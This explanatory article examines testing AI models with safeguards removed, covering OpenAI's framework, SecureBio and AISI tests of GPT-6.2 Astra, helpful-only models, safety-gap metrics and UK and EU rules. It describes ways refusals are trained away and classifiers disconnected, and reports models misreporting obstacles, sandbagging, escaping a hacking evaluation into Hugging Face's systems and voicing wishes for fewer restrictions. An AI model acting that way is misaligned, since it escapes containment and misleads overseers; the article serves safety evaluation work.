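# Testing AI models without safeguards first: the case for and against

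## What testing without safeguards first means

Testing an AI model without safeguards first means finding out what the model can do before deciding how to protect the public from it. A safeguard is anything added to stop a model from causing harm, such as training that teaches it to decline certain requests, a filter, a standing instruction, monitoring, or a check on who holds an account. A developer, or an outside group working with it, takes a copy of the model with some or all of its safeguards off and measures how much the copy could help with, say, hacking or making a biological weapon. The developer uses the results to choose safeguards for the public version, then tests that version too. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote a form of this sequence into its safety policy in 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, now also tests unprotected copies by arrangement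 with developers.

### One model through the sequence

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, had received several variants three weeks earlier, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The variants shared a checkpoint (a saved state of the trained model) but had different safeguards. One ran without its biological classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block those they score as dangerous. A "railfree" variant, which OpenAI has not released, had no biological safeguards, either in the model or around it. Others had all the protections of the public product.

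SecureBio found the model highly capable on biology benchmarks, with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct jump. The finding it ranks as most consequential concerned refusals on a benchmark of requests about evading screening, most likely the checks that suppliers of synthetic DNA run on orders. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused these requests, whereas earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused more readily in the same set-up. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. After it reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

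For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI disabled the cyber safeguards and had GPT-6.2 Astra try to hack into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The model got in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*; the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never got in. AISI published two weeks after the release, so its result is better evidence of what the model can do than of how OpenAI chose the protections.

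*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. In the quoted passages, OpenAI rates the model Critical for hacking, the top level in its policy, and High, one level lower, for biology and chemistry. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. It also reports that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) had declined, and that it adjusted the refusal boundaries in response. thezvi considers the decline only partly repaired.

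### What the testers switch off

Refusal training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so a tester cannot switch it off and usually needs the developer to provide a different variant. One such variant is a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but has not trained to refuse harmful ones.

The other safeguards sit outside the model. The system prompt is text that precedes each conversation and sets rules for it, and a tester can delete or replace it. Classifiers are separate programs that a developer can disconnect. Monitoring follows whole sessions or accounts, alerts staff and can lead to a ban. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system built that year for the company's internal training and test runs. Its detectors inspect the model's internal activity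 at every token (a word or a piece of one) and pass doubtful cases to more intensive automated investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes, and it uses roughly 20% as much computing as the runs it monitors. Although these detectors read the model's internals, a developer can remove them without changing the model.

Whether a safeguard is built into a model or surrounds it matters when someone obtains the model's parameters. Someone who steals them, or who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public and can be changed), doesn't get the surrounding safeguards. Refusal training is included in the copy, but the new owner may be able to train it away.

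"Unprotected" is therefore a matter of degree, and a test result means little unless the reader knows which safeguards were off. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets the standard for capability tests as a version of the model that almost never refuses the test tasks on safety grounds, run at its highest settings with the best available tools. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the results of even thorough elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. The safety gap is the difference between the dangerous ability people can get out of this version and what they can get out of the protected one.

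Containment, the barriers that keep a model under test away from outside systems and people, should stay in place throughout testing. It addresses a different danger than refusals do. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level. That requirement is compatible with testing a version that never refuses, as long as the containment and monitoring work.

### A capability, a tendency and a hole

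People on both sides of the debate call at least three different things a model's "weaknesses" without distinguishing between them.

A dangerous capability is something the model can do for whoever directs it, such as breaking into Zero Energy. The model has not malfunctioned when it does this, and defenders want the same skill for finding flaws in their own networks. Whether a capability is dangerous also depends on what else an attacker needs. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts two biology studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself. A model that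 scores high on a written test may therefore not give someone enough help to produce a usable weapon.

A harmful tendency is something the model does without anyone asking for it. According to thezvi, OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. CSIS stresses that a model can have a dangerous capability without a harmful tendency, or the reverse. It may help a criminal exactly as instructed, or it may break rules while trying to be useful but pose no great danger. The bad case is a model with both the capability and the tendency.

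The missing refusals that SecureBio found and the decline in jailbreak resistance are both failures of the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates such failures from other problems, at least in its layout, with one chapter on robustness, which covers jailbreaks, another on alignment, which covers the model's unprompted conduct, and another on capabilities.

Testers measure a dangerous capability best with the safeguards off, in a capability evaluation, because a refusal can hide what the model is able to do. An unprotected test can also expose a harmful tendency. Disconnecting a classifier leaves the model unchanged, but retraining a model to stop refusing may change its other habits, so the retrained copy may have a tendency that the product lacks, or lack one that the product has. A hole in a safeguard shows up only while that safeguard is running, so testers look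 for holes in a safeguard evaluation, where they try to get harmful help from the protected system.

SecureBio's case falls between the two kinds of test. The gap was in the model's refusals, so the testers had to leave those on. They had to turn the classifiers off to see the gap, because the system refused every time with all its protections on.

The distinction also matters to the dispute over publication. Announcing that a model can break into a company network gives attackers a reason to try using it that way, but they still need a way past its refusals, and publishing the exact wording that defeats those refusals gives them one.

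### The argument, taken apart

Supporters of the practice usually make a single argument, that a developer should find out the worst a model can do and then design safeguards for it. This argument combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

*Unprotected tests reveal risks that refusals hide.* This argument would fail if a determined user could already get everything out of the protected model, because the unprotected test would then reveal nothing new. It would also fail if the model held back during the test. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and lists it among the risks it is still studying, and removing refusals doesn't prevent it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested, which led thezvi to worry about its slightly lower scores on some biology tests.

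*The findings lead to better safeguards.* A developer can learn that a model is dangerous and do nothing useful about it. Most published safety policies include an if-then rule meant to prevent this, under which a given level of danger triggers a given level of protection. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the wording was often too loose to predict what a company would do. The SecureBio episode gives the claim some support, since a report led to a fix before release, but a partly protected variant prompted that fix and the railfree variant played no visible role in it.

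*The result is more reliable than refusals alone.* The usual argument is that developers who know the danger add layers of safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this design, which is intended to reduce dependence on any one layer, but describing the design doesn't show how well it works. There is a little evidence from GPT-6.2 Astra. On the screening task, the model itself almost never refused, but the full system still did, presumably because of the classifiers. That is only one task, and SecureBio's test was a benchmark rather than a sustained attack. If a single trick defeated both the refusals and the classifiers, the extra layer would add little protection.

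### Testing only the product as shipped

The alternative is to test only the product the company will sell, with its safeguards in place. Its great advantage is that it measures what users will encounter. Only a small group can use a version without safeguards, so a score from one describes a system that is not on the market. AISI warns that its Zero Energy results do not reflect performance in public deployment. OpenAI similarly notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its research settings differ from the ones customers use and that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. Testing the product also catches faults in how the parts work together, and it creates no dangerous copy for anyone to steal. On this view, if skilled people with plenty of time cannot get harmful help out of the finished system, it doesn't matter what another version would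 have done.

A tester who sees only refusals does not know whether the model cannot do the task or can do it but refuses. The difference matters if someone finds a new jailbreak or steals the parameters. A tester with access only to the production version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have found no problem on the screening task while one of the model's two safeguard layers was barely working. In practice, most supporters of testing without safeguards still want the product tested afterwards.

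Opponents of the practice also argue that weaknesses are less dangerous when outsiders do not know about them, a position known as security through obscurity, and that attackers can learn from published findings which weaknesses to exploit. Their third objection is that the test itself can do harm, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a hacking evaluation and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

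### From two scores to two reports

The before-and-after comparison goes back to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 18 December 2023. OpenAI planned to rate each model from low to critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would run the same evaluations before and after adding safeguards, which it called "mitigations". The pre-mitigation tests were to include copies fine-tuned for the particular misuse, to approach the worst known case. In a sample scorecard with invented values, persuasion and autonomy fall from medium to low after mitigation. In one sample entry, a model completes some freelance jobs with assistance before mitigation and no jobs afterwards.

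OpenAI would use the pre-mitigation score to decide what protections to develop and how to secure the model, reasoning that a thief could escape the mitigations. It would deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of medium or below, and develop further only those with a post-mitigation score of high or below. Much of this was still a plan. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the evaluations were all illustrative and that OpenAI had not yet launched the scorecard.

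Version 2, of April 2025, keeps the first half of the comparison and abandons the second. OpenAI still tests a version that hardly refuses. But in the change log OpenAI calls re-running the capability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach". It gives no reason there, though one is easy to supply. Capability tests tend to ask their questions plainly. A model with refusal training turns plain questions down, its score collapses, and the collapse is poor evidence about someone who rephrases the request forty times. (OpenAI had meant in 2023 to push the protected model to its worst case as well, so the flaw lay partly in the choice of instrument.)

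Instead of a second score, OpenAI now lists the plausible routes to severe harm, assigns safeguards to each, and decides how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. Suggested measures include how much effort expert attackers need to succeed, how many harmful requests a monitor catches, and how quickly staff patch a known jailbreak. The old scorecard became a Capabilities Report, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduces a separate Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both and judges the remaining risk. This approach better reflects the difference between a capability and a hole in the safeguards, but it is less clear to outsiders, who no longer get two comparable ratings. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it very unclear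 how much assurance would be enough.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a rewrite in progress. OpenAI has so far kept capabilities and safeguards separate. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still treats them in different parts. In the same month, OpenAI said that it evaluates both the model and its safeguards at every stage, beginning with research, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

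## How a version without safeguards is made and who may test it

OpenAI evaluates a model at every stage, which requires someone to supply a copy with its safeguards off. Developers can make one in four main ways, each of which leaves different safeguards in place.

### Four routes to an unprotected version

A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, then learns to follow instructions. During or after this second stage, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. One way to get a version without safeguards is to use a checkpoint saved before the refusal training began. Later training also adds useful skills, so this checkpoint may do worse than the finished model on the task being tested. It may also refuse some requests. In 2026, researchers gave several early models some instruction training on harmless mathematics and found that some of them still often refused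 harmful requests. They had presumably learned to refuse from their training text, which now includes many conversations with chatbots.

A helpful-only model also goes through the later training, but it isn't trained to refuse requests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI made a version of GPT-4o, one of its older models, by filtering safety-related questions and refusals out of the training examples, then rewarding the model for answering every query. A developer can also start from the finished model and train the refusals away, or edit the parameters directly to suppress whatever produces them. These methods don't affect the classifiers, and they may not remove every refusal. A helpful-only version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 still turned down some harmful requests when researchers tried it.

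Disconnecting the classifiers from a finished model is much simpler, and it leaves the same underlying model that customers will get, with all its refusal training. SecureBio used a variant of this kind to find the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals. If the refusals had worked, SecureBio would have learned very little about what the model could do.

The last route is to train the model further in a dangerous skill, using examples from a field such as virology or hacking, mainly to find out how good it can become. This training may also weaken the model's refusals. The tester decides which of the surrounding safeguards to leave on. This route most closely imitates what a well-funded thief would do, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model with a specific use in mind.

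Published descriptions don't always make clear which route the developer took. The US government, for instance, refers to models with "reduced or removed" safeguards, which could mean any of the four. At least one outside commentator has complained that the scores OpenAI used to call "unmitigated" came from models that already had a first round of safeguards, though testers had not yet found the gaps in them. A stricter test would assume that someone had stolen the model's parameters, so testers could retrain the model, tamper with its internals and try as many prompts as they liked. If testers count refusals as failed tasks, a partly protected model will look less capable than it is.

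### Why the score is a lower bound

Leftover refusals are only one reason for a low score. The score also depends on the prompts, tools and time that the testers gave the model. An attacker can use all of the testers' methods, plus any invented later, so the best test result is a minimum for what the attacker may eventually get out of the model.

A five-hour time limit would have reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on AISI's Zero Energy network to zero, because even its fastest break-in took more than five hours.

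Missing tools have a similar effect. A model that can only write text cannot check whether its code runs. With software that lets it run programs, keep notes and try again (engineers call this scaffolding), it may succeed at a task it had seemed unable to do.

Weak elicitation is harder to spot, because the results don't show what a better method would have found. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate their models' risks because they don't test versions specially trained in a dangerous skill. According to the essay, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and there was limited public evidence that it had done so. (OpenAI later trained a version of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in this way.) One commenter, whose team had helped start this sort of testing, recalled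 warning in 2022 that it would be "worse than useless" if companies never made the extra training an important part of it. The commenter recalled everyone agreeing that they would eventually do so. Another reader pointed out that scaffolding keeps improving after a release, so the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on the day it comes out.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to put a minimum level of effort into testing. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most serious risks, requires testers to get at least as much capability out of a model as the relevant misusers could. They must also match the tools the model will have in planned products and use methods that reduce the risk of the model deceiving them. The chapter provides for engineering support to find software bugs and leftover refusals,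 which can make scores artificially low. A company can meet all these terms and still miss a method that an attacker later discovers.

However, the lower bound applies to the tested task, not to real-world danger, as the contrast between CSIS's two biology studies suggests. Some scores also overstate the model's ability at the task itself. If the test questions appeared in the training data, the model may be repeating memorized answers rather than working them out. Calling a result a lower bound assumes that the testers have ruled this out.

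### What else changes when the refusals go

Retraining a model to stop refusing can also change behaviour unrelated to refusals. The results for GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* were fairly reassuring. The helpful-only version scored 7% on a measure of misalignment (roughly, how often a model gives harmful or hostile answers), and the score came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. The researchers did not see emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly across unrelated subjects.

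In 2026, the researchers who worked with the early models also compared five existing helpful-only models, with more worrying results. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two were versions of the Chinese Qwen models. One of the Qwen versions, Jinx, did worst. On a standard set of eight open-ended questions, it often recommended dangerous or criminal acts, and some of its answers expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much more rarely, and those generally expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Four of the five models endorsed users' delusions. Most would help with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they obeyed other system prompts.

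These models came from different developers who had not published their methods, so the comparison alone could not show what caused the problems. The researchers then removed the refusals from three ordinary models themselves by training them on examples of compliance with harmful requests, and many of the same problems appeared. When they instead used an equal quantity of harmless examples, the models kept refusing harmful requests and did not become egregiously misaligned. This is good evidence that the content of the training caused the problems, rather than retraining itself.

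How the safeguards are removed greatly affects the model's other behavior. In a smaller, informal experiment, another researcher found that models trained to comply in a plain, neutral style were much less misaligned than models trained to comply eagerly. Editing the parameters directly preserved more of the original behavior but left some refusals in place. The first group of researchers wrote a description of the character they wanted, a model that complies with everything but is otherwise consistent and well behaved. Training on questions about this description reduced the misalignment, though the models still often endorsed delusions. So a developer willing to do more work can get closer than most have to a test copy that lacks safeguards but is otherwise unchanged.

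These side effects matter less for conclusions about capabilities. If a helpful-only copy can break into a network, the skill almost certainly came from training that it shares with the product, since examples of compliance are a poor way to teach hacking. A user who got past the product's refusals could probably use the same skill. But if a copy has had extra training in hacking, its score shows what someone with the model's parameters could train it to do, which may be well beyond what any customer could get from it.

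Developers make helpful-only copies to see a model's full ability, but in one experiment the helpful-only Opus 4.5 was less reliable for this than the ordinary version. The researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems, along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in their system prompt. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5, which often identified the set-up as a test in its written reasoning and rejected the idea of underperforming. Most of the other helpful-only models underperformed no more than their ordinary counterparts. Testers can guard against deliberate underperformance by running harmless tasks on both versions and checking that the scores agree.

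Conclusions about tendencies are much less reliable, because the retraining can change those tendencies. A developer who wants to know whether the product will lie about its work has to test the product itself. The copy's tendencies still matter to the people running the test, because they may be about to give tools and a network connection to a model that has lost other safe behavior along with its refusals.

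### Who gets access

In the United States, the government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards so that CAISI can examine national security risks thoroughly. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

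Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* notes that these arrangements grew out of earlier voluntary agreements. It quotes an industry group, the Business Software Alliance, which praised CAISI for bringing companies together voluntarily. Voluntary access leaves the developer with a large say in which version the government sees. NIST does not say how many of the evaluations used unprotected versions or which safeguards were off. The figure of 40 evaluations is therefore weak evidence of how far CAISI gets past the models' refusals, though it is good evidence that CAISI tests often.

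The European Commission's code is more specific. Companies that sign it promise "adequate" access to a model for both their own evaluators and independent outside ones. This includes, "as appropriate", the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, "if it exists". The promise is much weaker than a right to test an unprotected version, because the company makes the first judgement of what is appropriate, and a company that has never made a helpful-only model doesn't have to make one.

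A company can also do without outside evaluators if it shows that the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. In the second case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when it judges the risk. Qualified evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, proper information security and, if they will see trade secrets, a confidentiality agreement. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting had assumed there would be between 5 and 15 such companies.

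The code is stricter about what a company must assess itself. Its definition of a "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, along with the most advanced and most widely used ones. A signatory therefore can't leave a helpful-only copy out of its risk assessment just because customers will never use it.

Testers also need enough time with the model. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, from design to analysis. SecureBio had roughly 15 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra before the release, though a group with its tests ready needs less time than one that has to design them.

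### Keeping the copy safe

The danger of keeping an unprotected version depends on how the developer made it. Turning off a finished model's classifiers is a setting on an account and creates no new parameters to steal, so the danger is that somebody misuses the account. A helpful-only model has its own parameters, which a thief could use at once. But a thief who stole the ordinary parameters could train the refusals away, so the helpful-only copy saves a skilled group little more than that step. It matters more to thieves who lack the skill or the computers to retrain a large model. The worst loss would be a copy with extra training in a dangerous skill, because the developer would also have done the attacker's research.

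An employee or outside evaluator with a working login could misuse the unprotected version without stealing it, by asking it harmful questions and keeping the answers. The usual remedy is to log and review what people ask. But companies that sign the European Commission's code promise not to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission. The promise is sensible, because a company that could read the test questions could prepare its next model for them. However, a developer may have a limited view of what outsiders do with its most dangerous copy unless the two sides agree on monitoring beforehand.

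For unreleased parameters in general, signatories promise to keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypt the parameters in storage and in transit, and set up alerts for when someone copies them to an unmanaged device. They also promise to limit the number of people with direct access, recheck permissions at least every six months, and run background checks on staff and contractors who might obtain the parameters. The code counts AI models among the possible insiders, so the measures include sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) to stop a model from copying itself out. The code defines a non-state attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation, which is far less than a foreign intelligence service could bring. This definition gives an idea of how strong the protection is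 expected to be.

All of these are promises that companies may not keep. The monitoring that OpenAI reports for its internal runs should help catch a model that misbehaves or an insider who misuses it on the company's own machines, but it gives no protection once somebody is running a stolen copy elsewhere.

### When a successful test is a crime

A hacking test can run against a simulated network, and a biology test can stop at written answers. A test of whether a model can produce child sexual abuse imagery has no such substitute, because if the model succeeds, the tester has created illegal material. The same problem affects tests of the product with its safeguards on, because a tester who gets past them may commit an offence by doing so.

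The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said that existing law either blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce child abuse images or exposed them to significant legal risk. Developers therefore could not identify when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked. The same problem applied to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. In November 2025 the UK government announced a legal defence for authorised testers. Its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child abuse imagery online, as possible testers. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the argument put to the House of Lords that month, which was also the general case for testing without safeguards first. It held that a company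 could learn what its models can do, identify the weaknesses and design out the harmful outputs.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but anyone who runs such a test relying on the Act alone takes the same legal risk as before. Since 29 June, ministers have had the power to create the defence through regulations, which Parliament has to approve. The Secretary of State then has to authorise the particular tester. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, and make a breach of the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

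The Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to generate such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence had not come into force by 25 August 2026. Once it is in force, a tester who trains a model further to bring out its ability to generate such images would be making a tool that the law forbids, though the testing defence can cover this offence. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the example of an organisation permitted to possess such a tool to determine its capabilities and prevent future crime.

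Authorised testing will make the custody problem acute, because the results are as dangerous to keep as the model. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government plans to have an expert group protect sensitive data, prevent illegal material from leaking and support researchers, who could find the work emotionally difficult. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners want the government to go further. The Act lets ministers permit the testing, but these sections do not require any developer to do it.

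## What refusals show and what they hide

Testers who have both an unprotected copy of a model and the public version can measure capability and compliance separately. Capability is how well the model can do something dangerous, which testers often record as the share of test questions it answers correctly. Compliance is the share of harmful requests it helps with instead of refusing. If a developer publishes only one of these measurements, outsiders have to guess the other and can be badly wrong.

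### Two scores, four kinds of model

Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit group that works on AI security, sorted models by both scores in a position paper of March 2025. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, considered what a developer could responsibly do with a model of each kind:

| | Helps with few harmful requests | Helps with many harmful requests |
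|---|---|---|
| Low dangerous capability | Probably safe to serve to customers, and to release openly | Possibly safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| High dangerous capability | Possibly safe to serve with restrictions, but not to release openly | Not fit for any release until the safeguards improve |

A refusal score measures how often a model declines to help, but not how much it could help if it complied. Suppose two models each refuse 95 out of 100 requests for help with a chemical weapon. One has only the chemistry of a school textbook, while the other could guide somebody through a difficult synthesis. Customers who ask plainly will hardly notice a difference. But if somebody finds a jailbreak or steals the parameters, the first model will give poor advice and the second will give good advice.

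Conversely, a capability score doesn't show how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Two models may both answer 80% of a set of hard virology questions correctly, even though one refuses nearly every dangerous request and the other refuses almost none. The developer of the first needs to guard its parameters and keep looking for jailbreaks, but the developer of the second shouldn't release it yet.

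Bowen and colleagues consider the objection that a developer doesn't need to measure both what a model can do and what it refuses. One convincing argument for safety is enough, and the developer can make it by showing either that the model can't do anything dangerous or that it reliably refuses to. They reply that the other measurement still helps the developer plan. Poor refusals in a harmless model are a warning about its successor. If a dangerous model refuses well, the developer still needs to test its capabilities to learn what it would face if the refusals failed.

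This reply concedes something about the harmless model, whose weak refusals do little damage today, but much less about the dangerous one. Nobody can try every wording of a request, so a run of refusals only shows that those particular prompts failed. A capability score is also limited, since it is only a lower bound on what the model can do, but a developer who relies on refusals alone has no estimate of how bad a mistake would be.

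When Bowen and colleagues published their paper, few companies reported test results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its 2024 model o1. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models without defining "low", Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, and Meta wrote only one sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1. The outside evaluations that Bowen and colleagues surveyed, including one by AISI, also mostly covered models with safeguards.

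### The case study of 2024's models

FAR.AI had no unprotected versions either, so Bowen and colleagues instead gave four public models about 400 multiple-choice questions from the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of knowledge that would be useful to a weapon-maker. The questions are harmless enough that the models almost never refused them. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests that somebody building a chemical weapon might make, and kept the 39 that a classifier rated unsafe. An automated grader judged whether each model had complied.

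| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it helped with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 10–15% |

The two OpenAI models had similar knowledge but behaved very differently, so a capability test alone would have missed the problem with GPT-4o. A refusal test alone would not have shown that o1 had far more knowledge than Gemini 1.5 Pro, because the two refused about equally often.

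To place the models in the table, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, used cut-offs of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, which they call arbitrary. By those cut-offs, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, o1 was fit for controlled use as long as its parameters stayed secret, and the other two might have been safe even to release openly. If 80% accuracy were acceptable, the same measurements would class all four as harmless, and GPT-4o's compliance would become a problem for some later model.

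The sample was also small. A model that helps with 5 of 39 requests has a measured rate of 13%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 27%, which includes the 20% cut-off. GPT-4o's measured rate of 50% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 35% to 65%, so it was almost certainly the most compliant of the four, but the evidence that the others were below the cut-off was weak. All four models are now out of date, and the case study is mainly useful for showing how to read the two scores together.

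### The safety gap as a number

Later in 2025 the same team combined the two scores into one. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate how much dangerous help a user could actually get by multiplying accuracy by compliance. They call the result "effective dangerous capabilities"; usable capability is a shorter name for it. The safety gap is the difference that the safeguards make:

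usable capability = accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = usable capability without safeguards − usable capability with safeguards

A hypothetical model answers 70% of the test questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests, so its usable capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. After testers remove its safeguards, accuracy falls to 68% and compliance rises to 95%, so usable capability becomes 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646. The safety gap is the difference, 0.646 − 0.035 = 0.611.

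A small gap can mean that the safeguards do almost nothing. If this model had complied with 90% of harmful requests from the start, its usable capability with safeguards would have been 0.63 and its gap only 0.016. A model with no dangerous knowledge could also have a small gap, so interpreting the gap requires the two values used to calculate it.

The formula can also overstate the capability of a weak model. WMDP questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses will get about a quarter of them right. If it also complied with every request, the formula would give it a usable capability of 0.25, about seven times that of the invented model with its safeguards on, even though its help would be worthless. The formula is therefore better for comparing versions of one model than for deciding how dangerous a model is.

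### Larger models, wider gaps

Dombrowski and colleagues applied the formula to two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured each model's accuracy on WMDP and its compliance with a new set of dangerous requests, before and after removing the safeguards. To keep refusals from affecting the accuracy score, they counted whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, even if it would have written something else.

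On the biology questions, Llama-3's accuracy rose with size, from around 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. The original 70-billion-parameter model was an exception and complied fairly often. Meta's refusal training had taught the models to refuse without removing the underlying knowledge.

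With their safeguards on, most of the Llama models had a usable capability below 0.05 whatever their size, so a tester who saw only these versions would have concluded that the larger models were no more dangerous than the smaller ones. With the safeguards off, usable capability grew with size, which widened the gap between the protected and unprotected versions. At 95% compliance, the smallest and largest Llama models' accuracy figures would give usable capabilities of roughly 0.52 and 0.81. The Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern. This is the best published support for the claim that unprotected tests reveal risks that refusals hide, at least for open-weight models of that generation.

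The estimate is rough, for reasons the researchers mostly acknowledge. A direct test would pose realistic dangerous questions and have experts check the answers. The researchers knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could help an attacker. They instead multiply a model's accuracy on harmless questions by its rate of compliance with dangerous ones, which assumes that it is equally accurate on both. If it is less accurate on the dangerous questions, the estimate is too high. Picking the right answer from four options is also easier than writing a procedure that works, and CSIS's comparison of a written biology task with laboratory work suggests how much difficulty may remain once the procedure is written.

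Multiple-choice scores can also miss damage to the model. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues also asked harmless trivia questions and had another model rate the answers. Depending on how they had removed the safeguards, quality either fell by 10 to 30 percentage points or barely changed, and larger models lost less. The accuracy scores didn't clearly show this loss. They add that their small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do, which would lead them to underestimate its abilities.

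Two families are too few to establish that the gap widens with size in general. Newer and broader evidence shows that refusals can be removed. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the university's engineers and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one.

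### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has run the largest recent comparison of refusals. Its pilot in July 2026 covered 27 models and nearly 2,500 prompts. The non-profit's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that the models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, a model opened with a refusal and then supplied the material. A grader who read only the opening would have counted 72% as refusals. Refusal rates also varied widely by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about several other kinds of weapon.

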